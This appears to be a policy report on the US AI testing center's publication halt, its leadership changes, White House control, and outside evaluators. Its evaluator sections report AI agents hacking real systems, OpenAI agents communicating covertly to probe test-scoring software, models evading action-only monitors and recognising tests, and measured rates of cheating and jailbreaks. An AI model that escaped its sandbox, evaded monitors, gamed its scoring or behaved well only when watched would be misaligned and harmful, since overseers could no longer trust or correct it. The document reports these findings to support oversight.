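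Newer Claude models attacked less often. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the institute disagree about whether this was because of better training or because the models knew they were being tested. The difference matters because a model that behaves well only when it detects a test may not behave well for customers. Outsiders know about the disagreement because the developer and the government tester published separate analyses of the same incident on the same day. No such paired analyses have appeared in the United States since the halt.

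The second publication, from December, is about monitoring. Companies that let AI agents work unsupervised often use another AI model as a monitor. The monitor reads an agent's actions, and sometimes its written reasoning, so that it can stop the agent before any harm is done. The institute has been checking in its pre-deployment tests whether this still works. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, found that many of the properties that monitors depend on are weakening, some "faster than we anticipated".

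UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that models increasingly solve hard problems without writing out their reasoning, and that they have become better at controlling what their reasoning reveals when asked. When testers told recent models to escape from weak simulated sandboxes, the models more often got past a monitor that could see only their actions. A pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases, which makes good behavior in such tests harder to interpret.

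OpenAI and Anthropic have credited the institute in their own documents with finding vulnerabilities, as Transformer noted in July, but the institute, like the center, depends on their consent. Jones (2026), in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*, reported on 9 September that Anthropic had for the first time released a model without British testing. At the time, the institute had paused its riskiest cyber tests because of the July incident. It could resume most of its testing only around 1 October, after it had tightened its controls on internet access and begun monitoring tests in real time, according to UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). It is unclear whether the pause influenced Anthropic's decision. Americans who rely on the institute depend on a foreign government's priorities and on companies that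 have no duty to cooperate with it.

### What developers disclose

Most leading developers publish a document, usually called a system card or model card, with each major model. It describes the tests they ran, what the model could do, how well its safeguards held, and often how it misbehaved. Some developers also publish risk reports, in which they use such results to argue that the remaining danger is acceptable. These documents are usually the fullest public account of a new American model's safety.

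Developers have better access to their models than anyone else. They can test every version of a model, including those they never release, and search the records of its training. Anthropic's investigation of several hacking incidents involved searches that no outside tester could have done without the company's help. In July the company searched about 141,000 transcripts of cyber tests and found three cases in which Claude models had broken into real outside systems. The models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the open internet. In August, Anthropic found a fourth case in transcripts that the first search had missed. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and used Claude to review the 9.2 million that an initial scan had flagged. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*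 (2026) reports that this search found no further cases of similar severity.

The fourth case also exposes a weakness of system cards. They can include only what the developer knew at release, and the developer may not have looked everywhere. The incident occurred in January 2026 and involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February. Anthropic discovered the incident only in August, while collecting transcripts to share with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, so it could not have described it in the documents published at launch.

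Anthropic's earlier system cards gave some warning of the incidents. The company identified two recurring problems in them: biased reasoning, in which Claude disregarded or misread evidence that it was on the real internet, and recklessness in pursuing a task. It wrote that previous system cards had described milder forms of both, but that the new cases were more serious.

The developer also has a conflict of interest because it interprets the results and writes the document, usually just as it starts to sell the product. Companies do publish embarrassing findings, as Anthropic did with these incidents, but readers see only what a company decided to include.

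### Independent evaluators

METR is best known for estimating a model's "time horizon", the length of task that the model can complete half the time. Its researchers measure a task's length by timing how long skilled people take to complete it, and most of the tasks are in software. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* on 20 November that the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months. The best public models had reached 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

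If that rate continued, horizons would grow about tenfold in a year and threefold in six months. A safety report published six months late would then describe models with about a third of the current horizon.

METR also included tasks that call for judgment, and the models did worse on these. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), relaying an article in MIT Technology Review, reports that METR's staff asked models to design new AI evaluations and considered none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

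METR didn't need special permission for this work because the models were public. For two other investigations in 2026, it went inside the companies on terms it had to negotiate.

The first investigation concerned the July attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, spent six days at OpenAI. They found that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from each other, had found a way to communicate through an improvised message board. The agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Their main aim seems to have been to understand the software that scored their test, rather than to steal the answers. The public could have learned much less from Hugging Face, which saw only the hacking.

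METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the conditions under which it was carried out. OpenAI set the range of dates that METR could examine. Earlier incidents during training, the company's own investigation and its plans to fix the problem were out of scope. METR took no payment, but it used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models for its experiments. Except where the report notes otherwise, OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions. The company originally planned a two-day visit, but it invited the researchers back twice after they raised questions about the data, and the second time it gave them a more complete set of transcripts. OpenAI was fairly generous, but it decided how much the investigators could do.

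Anthropic was more restrictive about what METR could publish from a study of how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. According to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR found that capabilities were advancing at roughly twice their earlier rate (plausibly about 1.3 to three times), and that AI's contribution to research probably accounted for most of the increase. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers.

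Outsiders therefore can't check the reasoning behind one of the year's most important findings about AI. People usually object to secret government tests for the same reason. METR had at least secured the right to say that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material. It is unclear whether the center has a similar right under its undisclosed agreements.

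In early December, Gray Swan, the security company whose hacking competition the center had helped analyze, launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its safety tests. The tracker has 17 benchmarks and reports on 78 models. The company writes the tests, runs them on new releases and publishes the results for each model by name. The table gives three measures for some of the newest models, and lower numbers are better. The first two columns show how often a single attempt got past the safeguards against helping with chemical or biological weapons. The third shows how often an agent cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios.

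| Model | Chemical safeguards broken (%) | Biological safeguards broken (%) | Runs with cheating (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4 | 2.9 | 0.8 |
| OpenAI GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3 | 3.3 | 1.1 |
| Google Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7 | 6.2 | 8.0 |

Other models cheated far more often. Google's Gemini 4 Hydrogen cheated in 18.6% of runs and its Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%, so customers can't tell how often a model cheats from which company made it.

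Gray Swan also pays members of the public to attack models. In a competition in November, 4,508 people made 5.7 million attempts and succeeded in 2.8% of them. The rate ranged from 0.3% for the most resistant model to 11.4% for the least.

Gray Swan sells AI security, so it benefits if companies worry about these risks. Its test questions are private, with the same drawback for outsiders as DualChem's. The weapons scores measure only how often safeguards fail, and a model that answers a forbidden question may still give useless instructions.

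### What state laws require

All of the disclosures described so far were voluntary, at least in their details. Three states have begun to require some of them.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers of frontier models (those with more than $500 million in annual revenue) to publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish a summary of their risk assessments and say how far outside evaluators were involved. The law thus made compulsory some of the information that developers already published by custom in system cards. It also protects whistleblowers and requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days.

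Those incident reports go to California's Office of Emergency Services, and the state's public records law doesn't cover them. Starting in 2027, the public is supposed to get an annual summary that combines and anonymizes the information. Companies can also redact their published documents to protect trade secrets, public safety or national security. The state government could therefore learn of a serious incident within two weeks, and the public could learn of it much later, without the name of the company.

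New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to *New York RAISE Act* (2026), an article in the trade publication The Paypers, the law also applies to frontier developers with more than $500 million in revenue and requires them to publish safety frameworks. They must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, and a first violation can cost them up to $1 million.

Illinois has gone further with SB 315, which also takes effect at the start of 2027. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028. The audits could fix a weakness in the other two laws, because anyone can read a company's safety framework but only someone with inside access can check whether the company follows it. Their value will depend largely on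 who the auditors are and how much they can publish, since the companies will have the same reasons for secrecy that Anthropic gave METR.

These laws deal more with paperwork and incidents than with testing. They don't set up a state laboratory to examine models, so the results developers must disclose will still come mostly from their own tests or from evaluators they have given access.

### Tests that need a government

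The center's testing was useful, but even without it, private evaluators can measure much of what an ordinary customer needs to know, such as whether an agent cheats or obeys instructions hidden in an email.

A government can also test closed models with their system-level safeguards off. According to NIST, the center and UK AISI did this with the American models in their Kimi K3 report. But a developer could give a private evaluator the same access.

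The government is hardest to replace when testers need classified information to judge a model's performance. Gray Swan can count how often a model agrees to help with a chemical weapon, and academic chemists can check much of the chemistry, but neither can compare the answer with classified weapons research. Any competent evaluator can see whether a model has taken over a simulated network, but only an intelligence agency can compare the model's methods with those foreign states are using.

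Much of this evidence has to stay secret, but the government could still announce its conclusion, for example that a model gives novices substantial help with a chemical weapon. Readers would have to take the finding on trust, as they do with METR's redacted study, and keep in mind that the administration wants American AI companies to succeed. But the government would have seen the evidence and would not be selling the model.

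UK AISI can use British expertise to supply some verdicts of this kind, as long as American companies keep submitting their models. The classified US tests under Executive Order 14409 cover only hacking, so no other American source can easily make up for the center's lack of published findings on biological and chemical weapons.

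## Two heads in four months, then an acting director

The center lost two directors between April and July 2026. Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, lost the job after four days. Chris Fall then ran the center for about three months. NIST director Arvind Raman took over as acting director in July, and by early December the Commerce Department had not announced a permanent successor.

| Head | Period | How it ended |
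|---|---|---|
| Elizabeth Kelly | February 2024 to February 2025 | Left soon after Trump took office |
| Not publicly clear | February 2025 to April 2026 | |
| Collin Burns | Four days in April 2026 | Removed |
| Chris Fall | Late April to July 2026 | Resigned |
| Arvind Raman (acting) | Since July 2026 | Still in office in early December |

### Before April 2026

Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo named Kelly as the first director on 7 February 2024. According to Akin Gump's *Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Leadership at U.S. AI Safety Institute* (2024), the job was to run the institute and coordinate its AI work with NIST, the Commerce Department and other agencies. Kelly left on 5 February 2025, just over two weeks after Trump's inauguration. Insurance Journal's *AI Safety Institute Director Leaves Role* (2025) lists the first testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic among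 the year's results.

It is unclear who ran the center for the next 14 months. In slides for an advisory committee, dated 27 March 2026, NIST (2026) listed Andrew Kane, the center's chief of staff, to introduce its work and named no director. A director would normally give that introduction, so the post may have been empty, though the slides don't prove it.

NIST itself had only a temporary head for much of this time. Craig Burkhardt, a former chief counsel for technology at the Commerce Department, became NIST's deputy director in January 2025 and would also act as director until a permanent one took office, according to the department's page *Craig Burkhardt*.

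### Why Burns lost the job

Mitchell reported on 23 April in the Daily Signal, a conservative news site, that the Commerce Department had chosen Burns but picked Fall instead while Burns was still "in the onboarding process." A Commerce official thanked Burns for his willingness to serve and said only that the department had decided to move in a different direction.

The Washington Post gave a different account. According to a summary by Hansen, a reporter for the trade publication MeriTalk, the Post reported that Burns was asked to resign after the White House realized he had worked for Anthropic. Transformer later wrote that the White House had stepped in to remove Burns four days into his tenure, and that people attributed this "in part" to the administration's antipathy toward the company.

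The two accounts are compatible on whether Burns had started work. A new federal employee can easily still be filling in forms on the fourth day, so he could have started and still been in onboarding. But Commerce presented the decision as its own and gave no reason, while the Post described a White House intervention and gave a reason for it.

The reported motive is plausible. Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had declared the company a supply-chain risk. The two sides were fighting over this in court when Burns was chosen. But the NSA was reportedly using Anthropic's Mythos Preview at the time, and the center still had its testing agreement with the company.

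Burns's LinkedIn profile listed Anthropic as his employer from December 2024, so it is odd that the White House only later "realized" where he had worked. Either nobody checked, or Commerce officials knew and didn't mind until the White House objected. The second seems more likely, but no official has confirmed it.

There was also a reasonable objection to the appointment, since Burns would have gone almost directly from Anthropic to an office that tests models from Anthropic and its competitors. The government could have handled this conflict of interest by keeping him out of decisions about his former employer. The Commerce official whom Mitchell quoted didn't mention the conflict, so there is no evidence that it played a part.

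Most outlets have since treated Burns's ties to Anthropic as the reason for the removal. PYMNTS's *US AI Safety Chief Chris Fall Resigns After 3 Months*, for example, cites a report in The Hill that the White House pushed Burns out because of them. These later reports may all rely on the Post's, so they are weaker evidence than independent reports would be. The removal is well established, but the reason for it, though widely reported, is not documented.

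### Fall's three months

Unlike Burns, who had been a researcher at AI companies, Fall had spent most of his career managing government science. He led the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term, held senior jobs at the Office of Naval Research and worked in the White House science office. He then spent more than three years at MITRE, a nonprofit that does research for the government. Just before he took over the center, he was already working at the Commerce Department as senior adviser to the deputy secretary, according to Bennet.

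The Commerce Department confirmed Fall's resignation on 20 July. It gave no details about the circumstances, according to Johnson's *Director of Commerce AI standards office out after three months*. A Commerce official told Axios that the appointment had always been meant to be temporary.

The department's April statement called Fall the center's "next Director" and praised the scientific leadership he would bring. It did not describe the appointment as temporary. Officials may have had a private understanding with Fall, or they may have called the appointment temporary afterwards to make a second quick departure look less embarrassing.

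The search for a successor gives some support to the official version. The same Commerce official said that Raman had been reviewing candidates for several weeks. Raman had become NIST director only on 30 June, 20 days before the department confirmed the resignation, so he must have started almost immediately. The department evidently knew by early July that it would need to replace Fall. This fits a planned departure, but it would also fit a sudden decision by Fall in late June.

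Fall left six weeks after the Wall Street Journal reported the order to stop publishing, and soon after the department lifted export controls it had imposed on Anthropic's models about two weeks earlier. Mitchell mentioned the export controls in reporting the resignation but did not say they caused it. Fall might have resigned over either episode, but nobody has reported that he did, and he does not seem to have explained his resignation in public.

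### How the post is filled

The commerce secretary appoints the center's director, as Raimondo did in 2024. If the Post's account of Burns's removal is right, the White House can in practice overrule the choice. The Senate has no role, and Fall took over within days of Burns's removal without a nomination or a hearing.

NIST's director does need Senate confirmation, and the Federal Vacancies Reform Act limits how long someone can fill that job temporarily. Axios (2025) reported that Burkhardt could serve as acting NIST director for 210 days after the vacancy began, or until about August 2025. The act covers only posts that require Senate confirmation, so it doesn't seem to apply to the center, and Raman could remain acting director indefinitely. Even if the limit did apply, it would not run out until mid-February 2027.

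Congress has never established the center in law, so no statute gives its director a fixed term or sets qualifications for the job. This makes it easy to appoint or remove a director. The administration replaced Burns within days, so Senate delays don't explain the much longer vacancy since July.

The Commerce Department said on 20 July that it expected to name a new director "in the coming weeks". NIST's page for the center listed no director in late November, and the department had still not named one by 5 December, nearly 20 weeks after its statement. By then Raman had run the center for longer than Fall had.

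Meanwhile, Trump filled a more prominent AI job in early October, when he chose Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead the new Super Intelligence Force, according to Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). Reuters described Clayton as the administration's "AI czar", a role vacant since David Sacks left it in March. Clayton coordinates AI policy across the government but does not run the center.

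### Who left and who stayed

The AP story that ABC News carried on 8 November reports that the center "has experienced departures" but gives no names, numbers or dates except for the two directors, so it is impossible to tell whether the center lost a few people to ordinary turnover or a large part of its staff of about 30.

A comparison with the leadership of 2024 helps a little. NIST's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Expansion of U.S. AI Safety Institute* lists five appointments in addition to Kelly and the chief technology officer, Elham Tabassi:

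- Paul Christiano, head of AI safety
- Adam Russell, chief vision officer
- Mara Campbell, acting chief operating officer and chief of staff
- Rob Reich, senior adviser
- Mark Latonero, head of international engagement

Kelly has left, and by March 2026 Kane had replaced Campbell as chief of staff. Christiano was still at the center in July, according to Transformer. He used to lead work at OpenAI on making language models behave as intended, and is probably the center's best-known researcher. Transformer gives his title as head of AI safety, but in MATS's *Paul Christiano*, an undated profile on the site of a training program for AI safety researchers, he calls himself a technical adviser. One of these titles may be out of date.

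Stevie Bergman, another senior staff member, spoke at a Washington conference in May 2026 as the center's head of applied systems, according to GovCIO Media. Bergman's group was working on obstacles to the use of AI agents in health care, finance and education. Kane, Christiano and Bergman all worked at the center before Fall left, but none of these sources shows who was still there in December. The White House plans to bring over three of the center's senior officials, whose names are not public, which could shrink this group further.

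### What an acting director can and can't do

A permanent director could matter most in negotiations with AI companies. Developers cooperate voluntarily, and they may want to deal with someone who will still be there when their next model is ready. According to NIST's slides from March, the agreements at stake give the center's staff early access to models and exempt them from the companies' terms of service so that they can try to break the safeguards.

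But the center made several agreements without a publicly known director. In early 2026 it agreed to help the General Services Administration evaluate AI models, and in March it signed its research agreement with OpenMined. It announced the agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on 5 May, 12 days after Mitchell reported Fall's selection, so people other than Fall probably did most of the negotiating. The center seems to have made no new agreement with a leading developer since Fall left, but that may mean little, because it already had agreements with most of the big American companies.

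Hiring is a more likely problem. In December 2025 the center appealed to AI experts in NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI*, offering federal jobs and guest researcher arrangements. NIST was evidently still worried about recruitment the following March, when it asked the advisory committee in its slides how to attract talented AI researchers faster. These difficulties began before Burns arrived. His removal may have made them worse, since many of the people best qualified to test frontier models work for the companies that make them, and a researcher at Anthropic now has reason to doubt that a job at the center would last. No one is publicly known to have declined a post there because of what happened to Burns or because the center had no director.

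Raman also runs NIST, so he must weigh the center's needs against those of the agency's other laboratories, whereas a full-time director could argue for the center alone. This could hurt the center when NIST divides up its money, but no one has documented a case. The best-known recent attempt to increase the center's budget failed in late June, while Fall was director. According to Transformer, a House spending rule kept lawmakers from formally proposing the larger sum.

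Raman has one advantage over his predecessors, which is his rank. The Senate confirms NIST's director, who usually also serves as under secretary of commerce. An official of that rank has easier access to the secretary than the head of a small unit does, and would be more awkward for the White House to remove after four days. It is not known whether Raman has used this position on the center's behalf.

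A director also speaks for the center, inside the government and in public. During the dispute over Anthropic's models, Fall held technical meetings with the company and administration officials, according to Transformer. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) reported that National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross was also holding technical meetings in Washington.

Fall had a smaller public role. When the department lifted the export controls, Anthropic announced that the center's researchers had tested its old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". The public thus heard the government tester's favorable verdict from the company that benefited from it. The center, which had a permanent director at the time, published no report of its own on the tests.

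There is equally little evidence that a permanent director can resist instructions. Fall was in office when officials took down the announcement of the new testing agreements in May and when they halted the reports in June. It is not known whether he objected to either decision. Senator Budd's office did not send Fall a copy of the letter asking for publication to resume. Budd apparently thought the director did not control that decision.

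### Whether the vacancy prolonged the halt

On 9 June, the Wall Street Journal reported that the center had been ordered to stop publishing. Fall was director until July, so a "leadership vacuum" does not explain the halt.

The center had also published a great deal without a publicly known director. Between Kelly's departure and Burns's arrival, it released its evaluations of DeepSeek's models and Kimi K2 Thinking, its research on cheating, and the draft guide to benchmark tests. If the post was empty in those months, the center could evidently work and publish without a director as long as nobody told it to stop.

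The vacancy could still have helped prolong the halt. Someone has to keep asking the White House when a temporary pause will end, and a full-time director whose reputation depended on the center would have more reason to do so than the new head of a much larger agency. The time to press the question was August, when the classified testing framework was finished and members of Congress were asking about the missing reports, but the center had only an acting director then.

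Events under Raman give this argument little support, however. The Kimi K3 report came out three days after the department confirmed Fall's resignation, and the center issued more guidance in the autumn, so having an acting director did not prevent publication in general. The center has published no evaluations of named models since July, but the White House had restricted such reports, and there is no sign that Fall had persuaded officials to lift the restriction either. He may have won an exception for the GLM-5.2 assessment, which NIST released three days before his resignation became public, but this is speculation.

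White House control explains more of these events than the vacancy does. If the reporting is right, White House officials removed Burns in April and helped silence the center in June. Around April, well before Fall left, Lutnick also invited two of them to help manage the center. A permanent director chosen by the same administration would have faced the same officials and had no more job security than Burns.

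The halt may have helped prolong the vacancy. Researchers usually want to publish their work, so a strong candidate might hesitate to lead a center that needs White House permission to publish, in a job that one predecessor held for four days. No candidate is known to have turned the post down for this reason, but such reluctance would help explain why the department, which replaced Burns within days, has taken more than four months to replace Fall.

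## Who the center answers to

Officially, the center answers to the director of NIST, who answers to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, who answers to the president. Since October 2026, anonymous officials have described a second line of authority to two White House officials, Michael Kratsios of the Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross. The administration has not publicly changed the official line or confirmed the second one.

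### The official chain of command

In June 2025, Lutnick renamed the center and shifted its focus toward the potential of commercial AI but kept it inside NIST, as Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* (2025) reported. He didn't need Congress because no statute defines the center. His directives also shaped its renegotiated agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Axios.

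The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, the text of Executive Order 14409, follows the same chain when it gives Commerce a say in the classified tests. The agencies that design the tests must also consult Kratsios and the White House chief of staff, Susan Wiles, whom Cairncross represents. This gives the two White House officials at least as much say over the tests as Commerce, but no authority over the center's own work.

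The center is not legally independent, though the AP story that ABC News carried in November calls it "independent". When Congress wants an agency to be independent, it usually protects the agency's leaders from dismissal. The Federal Trade Commission, for example, has five commissioners with seven-year terms, and no more than three may belong to the same party. Its statute lets the president remove them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. The center's director has no fixed term and no such protection, which is why Collin Burns could lose the job in four days.

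Even a commission is less protected from the president than it appears. Trump fired the FTC's two Democratic commissioners in March 2025 without giving any of the reasons for removal listed in the statute.

"Independent" can also mean independent of AI companies such as OpenAI. In May, Chris Fall, then the center's director, spoke of "independent, rigorous measurement science", according to AI Law Wiki (2026). The center can reasonably claim this independence because it doesn't sell models, but that doesn't exempt it from the president's orders.

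### Three accounts of White House control

The evidence for the second line of authority comes from two news reports. The Information published the first on 12 October, and Reuters relayed it the same day. The AP published the second on 8 November.

| Time | What reportedly happened | Who would supervise | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| About April 2026 | Lutnick invited two White House officials to co-manage the center | Kratsios and Cairncross | A senior Commerce official, speaking to The Information |
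| By 12 October | The administration planned to move three of the center's senior officials to the White House | Kratsios and Cairncross | The Information; its sources included a White House official |
| Shortly before 8 November | The center's officials were asked to report informally to a White House office | Not named | Two former government officials, speaking to the AP |

Reuters dates Lutnick's invitation to "six months ago", which would be around the time Burns was hired and removed. It doesn't say whether Kratsios and Cairncross accepted, or what managing the center together would have involved. They might have approved its publications and choice of models, or only attended a weekly meeting.

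Some later events suggest that the two men did gain influence. The Wall Street Journal linked Cairncross to the June order to stop publishing, and Senator Budd's office addressed its protest letter to both men and only copied Lutnick. The center is part of the Commerce Department, so Budd probably thought the decision was made outside the department.

Representative Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee that deals with the Chinese Communist Party, wrote to Lutnick instead. In a letter of 13 August, Khanna (2026) described the center as under "your Department's supervision". He asked Lutnick to justify the removal of its directors, the deletion of the page on its testing agreements and the blocking of its reports. Khanna blamed the White House for the directors' removal, so he was asking Lutnick to explain something others had reportedly done. He wanted an answer by 1 September,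 but Lutnick doesn't seem to have given one publicly.

The October plan is more specific, though Reuters doesn't say whether the three officials would leave the Commerce Department permanently. Agencies often lend staff to the White House for a limited time, and those employees keep their agency jobs. Either way, a unit of about 30 people would have three of its leaders working elsewhere.

Both officials cited by The Information had an interest in how the story looked. The White House official blamed the move on "coordination problems with the Commerce Department." The Commerce official's account, in which Lutnick had offered to share control months earlier, makes Lutnick look cooperative. But the two accounts came from opposite sides of a bureaucratic dispute and don't contradict each other, so it is more likely that Kratsios and Cairncross were involved.

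The AP's sources had already left the government, and Burke doesn't say whether they had taken part in the conversations or heard about them from former colleagues.

### One arrangement or several

The three accounts probably describe stages of the same shift. Lutnick offered to share control, the White House found this didn't work well enough, and it then tried to bring the center's leaders closer. The informal reporting arrangement the AP described could be a weaker form of the October plan, or a temporary arrangement until the three officials moved.

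But some details don't match. Moving the center to the White House is different from having it report there while it stays in Commerce. The AP also refers to a single office, while Kratsios and Cairncross run separate offices. The administration may have narrowed the plan to one of them, the AP's sources may have known only part of it, or the center's officials may have been asked to report to a third office.

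How much the public could find out would depend on which office it is. Kratsios and Cairncross hold Senate-confirmed posts, and officials in such posts regularly testify before Congress. OSTP must also answer Freedom of Information Act requests. The chief of staff needs no confirmation, and the president's closest aides are exempt from the act. No White House office has an inspector general, but the Commerce Department has one who can investigate the center.

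The government has not confirmed any of the three accounts on the record. Reuters could not immediately reach the White House or Commerce for comment, and the White House didn't answer the AP's specific questions. Officially, acting director Arvind Raman is still in charge.

### The Super Intelligence Force

The White House did send the Associated Press (AP) a statement about another body, saying that Trump had formally established his Super Intelligence Force, which he had announced on social media on 4 October. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it. According to the AP, the other members include FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) also lists Vice President JD Vance and Treasury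 Secretary Scott Bessent.

The Force is supposed to coordinate the government's efforts to keep America ahead in AI. It will also consult AI companies, consumers, public interest groups, religious organizations and operators of critical infrastructure. It reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Wiles, even though one of its members, Ferguson, leads a commission that Congress designed to be independent.

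The News International's *Trump's Super Intelligence Force* (2026) noted that Trump had not said what powers the Force would have or outlined any oversight. DiMolfetta (2026), in *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar*, wrote that Clayton would now lead broad discussions of domestic technology and economic policy, which is unusual work for an intelligence chief.

The Force's clearest task is to carry out the voluntary safety accord that leading AI companies signed in September. The accord involves six developers, according to *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026). Clayton may also let the industry set up its own organization to write safety and security standards. He used to chair the Securities and Exchange Commission, which supervises a similar arrangement in finance, where brokers fund and belong to a private body that regulates them.

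No one has publicly explained how the Force relates to the center. The October announcement, as the AP reported it, doesn't mention the center. The members named so far don't include anyone from Commerce, or Kratsios or Cairncross, the two officials who would reportedly supervise the center's leaders.

Their work could still easily overlap. The center's job includes helping industry write voluntary standards, which the new industry organization would also do. Somebody also has to check whether the companies keep their promises under the accord. The administration could give that job to the center, which already tests their models, or leave it to the industry. The White House's reply to the AP doesn't settle the matter. The White House may have mentioned the Force because it sees the center as part of that effort, or because it had a statement ready and didn't want to discuss the center.

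Clayton, who leads the Force, also oversees the intelligence agencies as a group. They include the NSA, whose director decides which models count as covered frontier models. Clayton therefore has closer official ties to the classified tests than to the center's tests.

### The case for a closer link

The White House official's complaint about coordination has some basis. Commerce chose Burns, and the White House reportedly had him removed. Commerce announced the center's new testing agreements in May, and the center then had to take the announcement down while the White House worked out its executive order. If the center's leaders had met weekly with Kratsios and Cairncross, they could probably have avoided both embarrassments.

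The second of these mistakes came after Lutnick's invitation, if the Commerce official's date is roughly right. Inviting two busy officials to co-manage the center evidently wasn't enough to prevent it. This supports moving the center's leaders, but it could equally support leaving the center alone and letting Commerce run it.

Testing also involves several agencies now. Reuters reports that the center has a role in the administration's framework for testing models before release, but it gives no details, and the administration has not announced such a role. If the center does have one, its staff must work with the NSA, the Treasury and CISA. The White House can settle a disagreement between those agencies, but a NIST official can't.

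The AP reported that other supporters hoped the center would gain prominence and perhaps money. Prominence is more likely, because presidents can propose a budget but Congress decides how much the center gets.

Britain's experience suggests that a testing body can work closely with a government's leaders without losing its credibility. UK AISI is part of a government department and has no regulatory powers. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, is also the prime minister's AI adviser, as Transformer noted. Yet the institute has published findings that embarrassed American companies, and even itself, and it has kept publishing. The American center reportedly received its order to stop publishing after the White House became more involved.

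The White House is also divided. In June, Gizmodo described a fight inside it over who should review the most powerful models and how much the public should see. Axios reported the same month that Cairncross had clashed with Bessent, and described Ryan Baasch of the National Economic Council as carrying on the work of David Sacks, who had warned Trump against government reviews of new models. Officials who moved from the center to the White House might end up working for one side in these disputes.

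### The case against it

The critics who told the AP that someone might alter or mute the center's findings have some reason for concern. The administration wants American AI companies to succeed, has largely left them to regulate themselves, and would be embarrassed if its own testers found a leading American model dangerous.

These pressures also exist at the Commerce Department. Lutnick is a political appointee who promotes American AI, and he described the center's DeepSeek results more strongly than the numbers justified. But under the official reporting chain, the center's reports pass through NIST, a measurement agency whose reputation depends on getting numbers right. A NIST director who let someone change a result would damage the agency's other work too. Officials who report directly to Kratsios or Cairncross would lose some of this protection.

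The White House could be too harsh on a company as well as too kind. The administration has been in a bitter dispute with Anthropic, and Burns reportedly lost the job because of his ties to the company. An official who wanted to punish Anthropic could press the center to describe its models as more dangerous than the tests showed. The critics in the AP story worry about deference to the industry, but a report biased against one company would be just as misleading.

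Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists wants nonpartisan or bipartisan experts to put policy into effect. Such experts would have more distance from politicians in the laboratory that the federation's *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration's AI Agenda* proposes for the Commerce Department. The laboratory would evaluate models, develop benchmarks and advise on export controls. It would be a federally funded research center, which an outside organization runs under a long-term agreement with an agency.

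The laboratory's scientists would not be federal employees, so the White House couldn't dismiss them as it reportedly dismissed Burns. But the government would still pay for the laboratory and could restrict what it published. The proposal presents the close partnership as a way to keep the laboratory's work in line with the agency's goals.

### What protects other government testers

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the car-testing agency in the AP's comparison, isn't independent either. It is part of the Transportation Department, and the president appoints its head. Yet few people worry that the White House will change a car's crash rating, for reasons that have little to do with whom the agency answers to.

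Congress has written the car-testing agency's duties into law. The agency can buy cars from ordinary dealers, so it doesn't need a manufacturer's permission to test them. It publishes its test procedures, and a manufacturer that doubts a result can repeat the test. A private insurance institute also crash-tests cars, and a large unexplained difference between its findings and the government's would attract attention.

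The most useful protection may be the window sticker on every new car. Federal law requires it to show the government's safety ratings or disclose that the agency hasn't rated the car, so an official can't suppress a bad rating without buyers seeing that it's missing.

The center depends on developers for access to unreleased models, and outsiders often can't repeat its tests. Because it has no duty to publish, the public can't tell when a report is missing. Open-weight Chinese models are easier to check independently, since the center can download them without the developer's help and outsiders can run their own tests on them.

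The center could copy some of these protections fairly easily, for example by announcing its tests and methods in advance. Full publication suits cars better than AI, because the details of an AI test could help someone cause harm, while crash test results don't help anyone cause crashes.

### What would show interference

Moving the center's officials closer to the White House would make interference easier, but it wouldn't be evidence that anyone had interfered. White House staff can also read a draft, or ask to see it before the press does, without changing its findings.

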